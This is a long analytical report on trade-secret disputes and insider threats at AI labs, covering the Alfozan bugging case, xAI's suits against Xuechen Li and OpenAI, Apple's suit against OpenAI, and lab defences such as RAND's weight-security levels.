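Prosecutors first described Alfozan's Saudi connections to persuade the court that he would flee. They said that throughout 2025 and 2026 he had been in frequent WhatsApp contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for a planned AI initiative in the kingdom. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), a blog summary of WIRED's reporting.

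Prosecutors also say that in August and September Alfozan was in touch with the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. The minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. Alfozan had allegedly asked an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company.

His lawyers deny that he stole trade secrets for Saudi Arabia or has any "special or covert ties" to its government. They describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive, Antena 3 reports.

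Alfozan's contacts with Saudi officials prove little on their own. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a venture partner at a Riyadh investment firm, so it would be odd if he knew none. The questions about Humain and the ministry are more suggestive, because they concerned OpenAI's discussions with the Saudi side. Even so, a man considering a job in the Saudi AI industry might have wanted the answers for himself. Prosecutors had not settled on a motive in October. They wrote that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

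The two sides also interpret his travel plans differently. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October and planned to travel with his wife and baby. They left without him on 10 October, the day after his arrest. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for the family's original tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military booked them another flight after the airline cancelled the first. The defence says that the person who booked it is the wife's brother-in-law, that she left because of a visa problem, and that she planned to return to support her husband, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal.

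William Pernik, then Alfozan's lawyer, said his client had booked the flight before the arrest and had an interview for American citizenship on 6 November. The defence stressed that he had lived in the country for fifteen years. The early booking suggests that he was not running from the FBI, but it doesn't show that he meant to come back. The citizenship interview is better evidence that he did, since someone leaving for good has less reason to pursue an application. If the brother-in-law explanation is right, the second booking looks like family help, but that explanation doesn't account for why the government would have paid for the first.

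### Detention and release

On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered in writing to cover any bail the court set and to issue him no travel documents. Tse asked whether the offer would stand at $10 million and said it seemed like "a blank check", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bail deters flight because a defendant who flees loses money that he or his friends can't spare, so a government guarantee made it less useful. The United States also has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia.

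By mid-November the prosecution's position had weakened. Prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The engineer's new lawyer, David Rizk, filed a motion for release, arguing that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for the trade-secret theory or for the "speculation" that his client was an unregistered agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was assuming, without support, that their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC.

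At the hearing on 24 November, Nick Parker, a prosecutor, told the court that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. He added that investigators "certainly" had evidence of trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier concession unless prosecutors were distinguishing between having a secret and stealing it, as the criminal law does, because theft under section 1832 depends on intent. On that reading, prosecutors can show that Alfozan had the material but lack evidence of what he intended to do with it.

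Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan must put up half, and three longtime friends guarantee the rest. He must also wear a GPS ankle monitor, keep a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. Chhabria had already questioned whether he should remain in custody without evidence for a more serious charge, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Tse was deciding only whether to hold Alfozan before trial, not whether he is innocent. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

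### Claims ahead of the evidence

When prosecutors announced the case in October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it showed why winning the "super intelligence race" was a national security prerogative. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, spoke of pursuing "those who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint", although the complaint contained no charge of theft. OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated", and prosecutors noted that the model was on sale at Amazon for $24.

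These statements may still be right. Hundreds of catalogued recordings are much stronger evidence of a serious breach than anything prosecutors had shown in October, and prosecutors could yet find a recipient. But officials warned the public of a foreign threat about five weeks before prosecutors conceded that they had no evidence of espionage. After similar claims in the Ding case, the public has reason to discount such announcements. The announcements may also harm other Saudi engineers. Pernik asked people not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality.

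### The Twitter precedent

When prosecutors opposed bail, they had in mind the precedent of Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015. His prosecutors said he gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents who posted on the platform, in return for a $42,000 watch and two $100,000 transfers. He told the FBI that the payments were for consulting and that he had passed on nothing confidential. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, of fraud, and of falsifying a document to obstruct the investigation.

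On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his obstruction conviction because he had created the false document in Seattle and prosecutors should have tried him there. The ruling did not affect his foreign-agent and fraud convictions, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. He had been sentenced to three and a half years and left prison in June 2025.

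Ali Alzabarah, another Twitter employee whom prosecutors accused of helping Saudi officials, left the United States before they could charge him. His departure was a good reason to worry about Alfozan leaving the country, but it is not evidence about whether Alfozan was spying. In the case against Abouammo, prosecutors could name an official, the information that official wanted, and the price, but they have not publicly alleged any such exchange in Alfozan's case.

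### Recruitment by job offer

A job offer is harder to interpret than a state's payment to an employee for particular files, which leaves evidence of a transaction. Companies and governments openly recruit engineers from American labs, and an engineer may lawfully accept. In the messages prosecutors have quoted, the royal appealed to Alfozan's career and to his country's need for him, but did not ask him for information.

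Alfozan, who as a child entered a Saudi programme for pupils gifted in science and mathematics, had heard a similar appeal long before he joined OpenAI. He said in a podcast that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, visiting the Bay Area in 2016, advised him to build up expertise in the United States and eventually bring it home. This is an ordinary national policy, and many people who study abroad hope to do the same. Shanghai's talent plan, to which Ding applied, offered technologists money to bring their skills to China.

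The danger is that the engineer may decide on his own that bringing his employer's secrets will make him more valuable. The state can then benefit without having asked for anything, and prosecutors may find no instruction, payment or handover. Section 1831 can still apply, but they would have to prove intent from the engineer's own words and conduct. The timing helps prosecutors more here than it did in the case against Ding, whose known dealings with state bodies came months after his uploads. Alfozan's alleged recordings and his contacts with Saudi officials both date from September 2026, though nothing on the public record connects the two.

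An employee's wish to return to their home country someday is a poor warning sign because it is common and usually harmless. Repeated questions about meetings unrelated to their job are a better one, and a lab can look for those in employees of any nationality.

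## Researchers who move to rival labs: xAI, OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Apple

Engineers also get job offers from rival American labs, and an employer can sue if it suspects they took secrets with them. The fullest example so far is a pair of lawsuits by xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and a month later it sued OpenAI. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI for the second and last time, while the suit against Li was still active. xAI had described its former employees' actions in detail but had said very little about OpenAI's own conduct.

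### The case against Xuechen Li

Li earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford and joined xAI in early 2024, as one of about twenty early engineers on Grok. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* sets out the company's account. Li received $4.7 million early in the summer of 2025, then persuaded xAI to cash in another $2.2 million of his shares. On the day this money became available, he allegedly copied confidential documents from his work laptop to a personal system. He resigned three days later, on 28 July.

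xAI alleges that Li hid the copying by deleting his browser history and system logs and by renaming and compressing the files. After resigning he signed a statement that he had returned the company's property and deleted any copies, which xAI says was false. It also says that he later admitted the theft, both aloud and in a handwritten document. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). The alleged admission is potentially the strongest evidence against him, though much depends on what exactly he wrote and in what circumstances. The share sales are weaker evidence, because anyone planning to leave a private company might want to sell first.

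xAI and OpenAI disagree about when OpenAI offered Li a job. xAI says Li had accepted the offer before he resigned. OpenAI said in its formal answer to xAI's later suit that it made the offer on 28 July and Li accepted by 1 August, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. If OpenAI is right, the alleged copying came three days before the offer. That timing makes the offer look less like payment for files, though Li and OpenAI were already talking and could have reached an understanding earlier.

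On 2 September 2025 xAI obtained a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that a judge can issue before hearing all the evidence. It required Li to hand over his devices and accounts. It also barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer.

Li also faces a criminal investigation. According to his court filings, FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued him, and took three phones and several computers. He has the right not to incriminate himself, but the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in comments collected by Beck Reed Riden that xAI could ask the court to hold his silence against him in the civil case, while any answers he gave could help the prosecutors. What Li has or hasn't said is therefore weak evidence of what he did.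 To convict him of trade-secret theft, prosecutors would have to prove his intent, as they did in the case of Linwei Ding.

### Eight departures

Eight engineers and executives left xAI for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. In its suit against OpenAI, xAI claimed that these departures were part of a scheme to get its secrets. It accused Li of taking Grok's source code and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code to his own device by AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer. It also alleged that a finance executive had taken plans for expanding its data centres. xAI said that several of those who left had talked with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

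OpenAI answered that Li had never worked there and that Fraiture had deleted anything he downloaded before he started. xAI had described a cloud-storage link from the recruiter as a way to collect stolen code, but OpenAI produced screenshots to show that the link led to a packet about employee benefits. OpenAI's law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used a trade secret. OpenAI also called the lawsuit part of Musk's "ongoing campaign of harassment", according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. Musk co-founded OpenAI and has fought it in court over its conversion to a for-profit company, so neither side is impartial about the other's motives.

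Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Brittain's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her remark that xAI had instead pointed to eight employees who left at around the same time. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a plausible claim. Lin therefore did not decide whether OpenAI was innocent or whether anyone had taken anything from xAI.

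Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company misappropriates a trade secret if it wrongfully acquires, discloses or uses the secret. Acquisition is wrongful if the company knew or had reason to know that somebody had obtained the secret by improper means. xAI could try to hold OpenAI liable for OpenAI's own conduct, such as encouraging a theft, or for what its employees did in the course of their work.

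Neither route succeeded in February. xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received the files, built them into its systems or made anyone's job conditional on handing them over. Li and Fraiture had allegedly copied the material while they still worked for xAI, so they were not acting as OpenAI's employees then. xAI also had not plausibly alleged that they later used it at OpenAI.

Li could not have used xAI's secrets at OpenAI, because he never started work there. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, points out that this was partly xAI's own doing, since it had won a restraining order that kept him out of OpenAI and so could not argue that he had used its secrets there. Getting the order was probably still the right decision. If xAI really believed that he had its source code, it could hardly have let him start work at a competitor to strengthen a later lawsuit.

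xAI then asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused on 9 March, saying that it should have investigated the facts before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees.

### What it takes to acquire a secret

The complaint that xAI filed in March depended on a single event, a presentation that Li gave to OpenAI's engineers while the company was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he disclosed techniques behind Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The techniques involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs, and other training done after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. xAI said that OpenAI was "lagging" in such techniques and so had a reason to want them.

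Lin dismissed this version on 15 June without permission to amend it. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026), a legal commentary, gives the fullest account of her reasoning. One problem was xAI's allegation that OpenAI knew it was receiving trade secrets, which relied on the claim that Li had shown or read out a slide with the word "confidential" on it. That would show knowledge only if the engineers in the room understood that the label referred to xAI's information and realised that the information was a trade secret, not just sensitive. The label might instead have referred to Li's promise to keep OpenAI's recruitment process private. When an innocent explanation is equally plausible, a plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit must allege facts that tend to exclude it, and xAI had none.

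The innocent reading of the label is a little strained. If a rival lab's engineer presented a slide about training methods marked "confidential", most people would probably think first of the rival's secrets. But xAI would have lost even if the slide had been stronger evidence, because Lin also held that a company doesn't acquire a secret just by listening to a presentation. It has to do something to get the secret, and xAI had alleged at most "passive receipt". A candidate who volunteers his employer's secrets may be liable himself without making the listeners liable.

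xAI tried to show that OpenAI had done more than listen. It said OpenAI had asked Li about his past projects and considered where he would fit best. Lin called these questions "routine", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Treating them as encouragement to steal, she wrote, would "potentially expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

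The rule about passive receipt works better for files than for ideas. A company can delete an unwanted file, but its engineers can't forget how a competitor trains its models once they have heard it. RAND's workshop participants thought that some of the most valuable methods in AI were short enough to leak in a conversation, and candidates giving job presentations talk at length with experts. The ruling still doesn't allow a company to exploit whatever it hears, because using a secret is a separate form of misappropriation. A lab could be liable if it built a technique into its next model knowing that the candidate had no right to reveal it.

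It would be hard to prove that a lab had used a stolen method. In older cases the evidence was often visible from outside. Beck Reed Riden cites a software maker whose product contained the same odd bugs as its competitor's, and a self-driving car company, AllRide, that demonstrated advanced abilities ten weeks after an executive left its competitor WeRide. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the court found this persuasive enough to grant an injunction. Language models provide few such clues. All the leading labs improve quickly, and a sudden gain on mathematics problems could come from a stolen method, a method the lab worked out for itself, or more computing power.

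A plaintiff therefore needs evidence from inside the rival's systems but has to make a plausible case before a court will let it look there. This seems unfair to a company that has lost a secret, but it would be worse if the departure of eight people were enough to open a competitor's code and internal messages to inspection. Labs lose staff to each other all the time, and each could use its losses to examine the others' work. Lin was probably right to dismiss the case given what xAI alleged, although a lab that uses a stolen method discreetly may never be held liable.

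xAI gave notice of appeal on 13 July 2026. Hours later OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, according to Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. To win them, OpenAI must show both that the claim had no reasonable basis and that xAI brought it in bad faith. It says it wrote to xAI before the lawsuit to explain that there was no evidence and to ask for any facts behind the claim, and that xAI responded by suing.

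xAI replied in August that the suit rested on evidence that former employees had taken confidential information, according to Clough (2026), in *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid*. That evidence says little about OpenAI's conduct, which is why the suit failed, but it may be enough to save xAI from paying. Courts rarely award costs on this ground and have refused them even when a trade-secret claim was weak. There is no public report of a decision on the costs or on the appeal.

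### What a researcher may take in her head

California, where OpenAI and many of its competitors have their offices, voids non-compete agreements, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Such agreements could otherwise prevent many of these disputes. Since January 2024, employees in California can sue over a non-compete clause, even one signed in another state, and employers have had to notify staff that existing clauses have no effect.

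This leaves trade-secret law as one of the few ways for a company to limit what a competitor gains by hiring away its staff. Mondaq suggests this adds to the pressure to sue. American companies and individuals filed 1,552 trade-secret cases in federal courts in 2025, about a fifth more than the year before. California's ban cannot explain the whole increase, since the figure is nationwide and the ban is much older.

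Courts in many places outside California accept the "inevitable disclosure" argument, which holds that an employee who takes a very similar job elsewhere is bound to use the former employer's secrets. California's courts reject it because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete agreement after the fact. In *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), a California appeal court held that a company may hire people who retain a competitor's knowledge, provided that nobody commits a separate wrong. Apple won that case as the defendant, and OpenAI can now cite the ruling against Apple.

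A researcher may use her general skill in a new job but not her former employer's trade secrets. This distinction is easy to apply to a folder of source code but much harder to apply to what she learned on the job.

Suppose Ines, a researcher at one lab, is training models to write mathematical proofs by having a second model mark every step. The method works well on small models, but large ones learn to write long, neat steps that earn good marks without advancing the proof. After four months and $5 million of computing time, the lab abandons the method and publishes nothing. Ines then moves to a competitor, and in her second week a colleague proposes the same method.

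The failure could well be a trade secret. It is valuable because competitors don't know about it, and one who did would save $5 million. If Ines had brought the experiment's records with her, she would be in the same position as an engineer who took source code. She would still disclose the result if she recited from memory the settings her old team tried and the model size at which training broke down, and leaving the records behind would not make that lawful.

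But nobody could reasonably expect Ines to join the project with enthusiasm. She can say that she would rather work on something else, and a court that punished her for it would be requiring her to help waste her new employer's money. She might also say that she is sceptical and suggest trying the method on a large model early. Her colleague then spends $50,000 on a test and sees it fail, which saves the new lab almost as much as if she had brought the records. Discovering something by experiment is lawful, though he knew where to look because of her. Her former employer would probably never hear of the remark, and it would be hard to distinguish from an experienced researcher's ordinary caution.

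Her new manager must also be careful. Under Lin's reasoning, he may ask what Ines worked on and what she is good at. But if he asks for the settings that failed, he is no longer a passive recipient, and he has good reason to know whose information it is.

### Barret Zoph and Thinking Machines

The allegations against Barret Zoph are much less specific. Zoph was a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by Mira Murati, who had previously held the same post at OpenAI. Thinking Machines dismissed him on 14 January 2026, and OpenAI announced the same day that it was rehiring him and two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz.

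Murati told her staff that the reason was "unethical conduct", according to a report cited in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* says an unnamed source told Wired that Zoph had passed confidential company information to competitors. The Decoder's own guess is that OpenAI would be "the obvious candidate". Zoph, OpenAI and Thinking Machines either did not respond to Kahn and Goldman or declined to comment on the record.

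Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, gave a different account in a memo to staff. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Of the reported "unethical reasons", she wrote: "We do not share these concerns." In the passage the press quoted, she did not address whether Zoph had shared information. OpenAI had also just hired Zoph, so it had an interest in clearing him.

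The timing fits either account. Thinking Machines may have discovered misconduct when it looked into his departure, or Murati may have been angry that a co-founder was leaving. Simo said the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", so Zoph was apparently discussing a return to OpenAI before he told Murati. Most people discuss a new job before telling their employer, so this isn't evidence that he shared secrets. The claim that he did has one anonymous source, and there is no public account of what he is supposed to have shared, so probably nobody outside the two companies knows whether it is true.

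### Apple and OpenAI accuse each other

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, less than a month after xAI's final defeat. OpenAI is developing its first consumer devices, and Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work there. Apple also sued io Products, the hardware start-up OpenAI bought in 2025, and two of the former employees. Tang Tan led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Chang Liu is an electrical engineer who joined OpenAI in January 2026.

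Apple alleges that Liu kept a company laptop and used a software bug to reach Apple's internal files while working for OpenAI. He allegedly wrote to a friend still at Apple, "LOL, I found out I can access the (network storage), so funny," according to The Straits Times' *LOL, I found out I can access the network storage*. Apple also accuses Tan of using job interviews to learn about unreleased products. He allegedly told candidates to bring "actual parts" and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions. One candidate wrote that he was surprised people had brought unreleased hardware.

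Mondaq comments that the complaint reads as though Apple's lawyers had Lin's ruling open beside them. The comparison shows what xAI's case lacked.

| | xAI's final complaint | Apple's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| How the secrets allegedly reached OpenAI | Li described training techniques in a presentation | Liu downloaded files while at OpenAI; candidates brought parts to interviews |
| What OpenAI allegedly did | Invited Li to present and asked about his work | Asked candidates for parts, designs and prototypes |
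| What OpenAI allegedly knew | A slide said "confidential" | Tan had an internal Apple document about security checks on leavers and passed it to recruits |
| Alleged use | None beyond hearing the presentation | Had an Apple supplier carry out Apple's metal-finishing process |

These are Apple's allegations, and OpenAI denies them. In October it told the court that Apple was presenting "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation" to stop employees from leaving. Information Age (2026) reported in July that neither Tan nor Liu had commented publicly.

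OpenAI's argument about interviews succeeded against xAI, but it is weaker here because Tan allegedly asked a battery engineer to bring an unreleased battery, which goes beyond routine questions about her work. The argument may be stronger against the vaguer parts of the complaint, such as the claim that former Apple employees shared what they knew of Apple's plans. For those claims, the court will have to separate Apple's secrets from the employees' own experience.

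The early rulings have favoured Apple. A federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster schedule and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* describes the agreement as voluntary, but Apple has since said that the court "ordered" OpenAI to stop using its information. The difference matters little in practice because Davila can enforce the agreement. He has not decided whether anyone stole trade secrets.

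Hours before that hearing, OpenAI made much the same accusation against Apple. It said that a former employee had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. The employee had left Apple for OpenAI and returned after six months, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple*. The files allegedly included supplier details and pictures of unreleased hardware. OpenAI also said that the employee had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* (Berg, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court for time to investigate and perhaps bring its own claims.

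Apple answered that it has policies to stop new employees from using a former employer's confidential information, and that it had found no evidence to support the accusation. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its legal position resembles xAI's in that it knows more about what its former employee did than about what Apple did. The alleged presentation to executives would help OpenAI's case only if Apple sought the information or later used it.

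On 27 November OpenAI countersued. CNN's *OpenAI countersues Apple in ongoing trade secrets fight* describes claims that are mostly about how Apple treats people who leave. OpenAI says that Apple encourages staff to keep work files in their personal iCloud and iMessage accounts, then makes those joining a competitor leave the day they give notice. According to OpenAI, this gives them no chance to separate the company's files from their own, and Apple can later accuse them of theft. Apple replied that it trains staff to keep work and personal files apart and doesn't pursue people who accidentally keep files. It called the countersuit an attempt to distract from its own case, which it says is about deliberate theft. Both companies want a jury trial.

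OpenAI's complaint plausibly explains how an honest engineer could end up with files they shouldn't have. It does not explain the allegation that Liu logged in to a former employer's network, because failing to clear out an iCloud account would not cause that.

### What leavers owe the people who stay

Murati could found Thinking Machines with colleagues from OpenAI because California law did not let OpenAI bar them from working for a competitor, and OpenAI could take several of them back for the same reason. Each move also spreads knowledge. Researchers who have seen two labs' methods can combine them, and they bring what they learned about testing and containing models as well as about making them more capable.

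Being able to leave also gives staff leverage, most visibly over pay. Kahn and Goldman report cash packages of up to seven figures for leading researchers, and The San Francisco Standard mentions offers in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Less famous employees have less bargaining power, but if they can find an equivalent job within a few weeks, they risk less by objecting to a decision or refusing to work on a release that seems unsafe. Under a non-compete agreement, they might have to choose between keeping quiet and leaving the field for a year.

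None of this justifies taking files. Everyone at a lab relies on their colleagues to keep its secrets, and many hold shares whose value depends on that secrecy. If xAI's account of Li is true, he sold about $7 million of his own shares and then took the information that supported the value of his colleagues' shares.

The disputes also hurt people who change jobs honestly. OpenAI objected that xAI's lawsuit named former employees whom xAI had not accused of taking anything. Apple's lawyer conceded at the October hearing that OpenAI did not have "400 bad apples", only a few, but all 400 now work under suspicion. Employers become less trusting too. In a rare concession, Apple let Tan stay for months after he gave notice so that he could manage the handover. According to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, he was already working on the new hardware venture. When Paul Meade, the head of Apple's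 smart-glasses work, left for OpenAI in June 2026, Apple did not let him stay on.

Researchers can mostly stay out of court by taking only what is in their heads, but they can still be disloyal to the lab they are leaving. Apple alleges that OpenAI encouraged candidates to study confidential material before their interviews, while Apple still employed them. Memorising a design for that purpose is much the same as copying it. Ines worked on her failed experiment for four months and could not have done her job without learning about it. But a researcher who spends her last week reading about projects she has no part in is collecting information for her next employer, even if she saves no files.

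## How labs guard against their own staff

Most defences against insiders limit what each employee can access. A departing researcher will still remember her own work, but she will know less about other people's projects. These limits protect model weights fairly well, because weights are enormous files that few people need to handle. They do much less to protect documents and conversations, which almost all publicly known cases have involved.

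### RAND's five levels

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government officials and security staff from frontier companies, and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It sorts attackers into five classes by the people, money and time behind an operation, and defines a security level (SL) for each class.

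| Level | Attackers a lab at this level should stop | Rough upper limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
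| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND first includes insiders at SL3, in the same class as criminal hackers and terrorists, and this class covers a disgruntled engineer who acts alone. But each class of attacker has all the abilities of the weaker ones, and RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. A lab might therefore be safe from a disgruntled engineer acting alone and still lose its model weights to the same engineer if an intelligence service helps him.

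These levels are based more on judgement than on measurement. Only two of the 32 interviewees specialised in insider threats, and the experts disagreed widely about the feasibility of attacks through people. But they agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that guarding against them deserves a lot of effort. That agreement is probably more reliable than the exact line between SL3 and SL4.

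RAND says labs can immediately cut the number of people with access to the weights, set up an insider-threat programme, and hire outsiders to attack the company as a test. An insider-threat programme brings together security, personnel and legal staff to look for signs of trouble that none of them would notice alone. RAND also recommends interfaces that let employees use a model without being able to copy it.

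In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to training methods, listing 44 kinds of attack and defining a separate set of five levels. Limits on file access do little to protect methods short enough to leak in conversation.

### The main defences and the known cases

The most basic defence is to let employees open only the files their work requires. When fewer people have access, outsiders have fewer people to bribe or blackmail, and a theft is easier to trace. Google seems to have given access widely. Linwei Ding's lawyers said at his trial that more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents in the case. Tighter limits might have kept him from some of the chip designs, though as an engineer working on data-centre software, he had good reason to read part of what he took.

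Two-party authorisation requires an employee to get a colleague's approval before accessing the weights, so a lone thief has to recruit or deceive someone. The protection weakens if approval becomes a habit, because a colleague who approves thirty requests a day has probably stopped reading them. Approval is also too slow to require for everything, so labs reserve it for their most valuable files. Two-party authorisation would probably have changed little in the known cases, since neither Ding nor the engineers in the later disputes are accused of taking weights. That could mean that controls on weights work, or that labs have missed thefts.

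Limits on outgoing data help protect a model's weights because the weights are so large. Suppose they take up two terabytes and the lab lets no more than 50 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold them. Copying the whole model would take forty days, which would give the security team a good chance of noticing. The same limit would not have slowed Ding, because 14,000 pages of documents are tiny by comparison. To protect documents, a lab has to restrict where files can go, for instance by blocking transfers to personal cloud accounts.

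Logs record who opened, copied or sent each file, and software or analysts search them for unusual activity. Ding uploaded files for about eleven months, and Google locked him out only after it learned of his pitch in Beijing. The logs were more useful afterwards, when prosecutors matched his uploads to his dealings with investors. Comparing his badge scans with his network connections might have helped earlier. An intern scanned Ding's badge at Google's offices while he was in China, so the two records should have shown conflicting locations.

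OpenAI's security team had to find the recorder behind a conference-room television before the company could use its own AI to work out who had planted it, as OpenAI says it did, according to the Los Angeles Times. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, who has pleaded not guilty. Searching rooms is an old defence and one of the few that protect speech. Only executives and their assistants could book that room, but a booking rule does not physically stop others from entering. Prosecutors also say that Alfozan's phone held photographs of equipment in other meeting rooms, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, so searching one room would not have been enough.

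Vetting checks a person's history, finances and outside ties. When companies do it only at hiring, it can catch an agent sent by a rival, but not an employee who becomes disloyal later. Google hired Ding in 2019, three years before his first upload. A yearly duty to declare outside work would have forced him to disclose his two Chinese companies or lie about them. He might well have lied, since prosecutors say he hid much else, but investigators could have checked his signed declaration.

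Apple's suit against OpenAI contains perhaps the clearest example of a case where removing a departing employee's access would have mattered. Apple claims that Chang Liu kept his laptop and downloaded dozens of files from its network after he joined OpenAI, including one collection of more than 1,000 pages, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI denies Apple's allegations, and no court has tested them. If Apple is right, recovering the laptop and ending every open session on Liu's last day at Apple would have prevented the downloads. Closing a leaver's account doesn't stop remaining staff from passing on information, however, and Apple also says that an employee who stayed kept sharing internal information with Liu, as Fortune (2026) reports.

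Safeguards that start on an employee's last day can come too late, and so can closer monitoring after someone gives notice. xAI alleges that Xuechen Li, who denies wrongdoing, copied its files three days before he resigned. Signed exit declarations are an even weaker barrier. In another case, the US Department of Justice alleges that engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other companies gave their employers false affidavits about what they had done. Exit declarations are still useful, because a false one is good evidence of intent.

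### What the labs say they do

Labs do not publish the RAND security level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, could give only a personal estimate, and said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale for its targets, recommending protection from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, but targets are weak evidence of current practice. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) expresses the hope that labs can reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and workforce because these take years to plan, which suggests that nobody is close yet. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had warned its board that the company's defences against foreign spies were inadequate.

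Anthropic has described its safeguards in the most detail. In May 2025 it activated safeguards it calls ASL-3, for models that might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights, limits on outgoing data, and computers that run only approved software. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In its full report, Anthropic admitted that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

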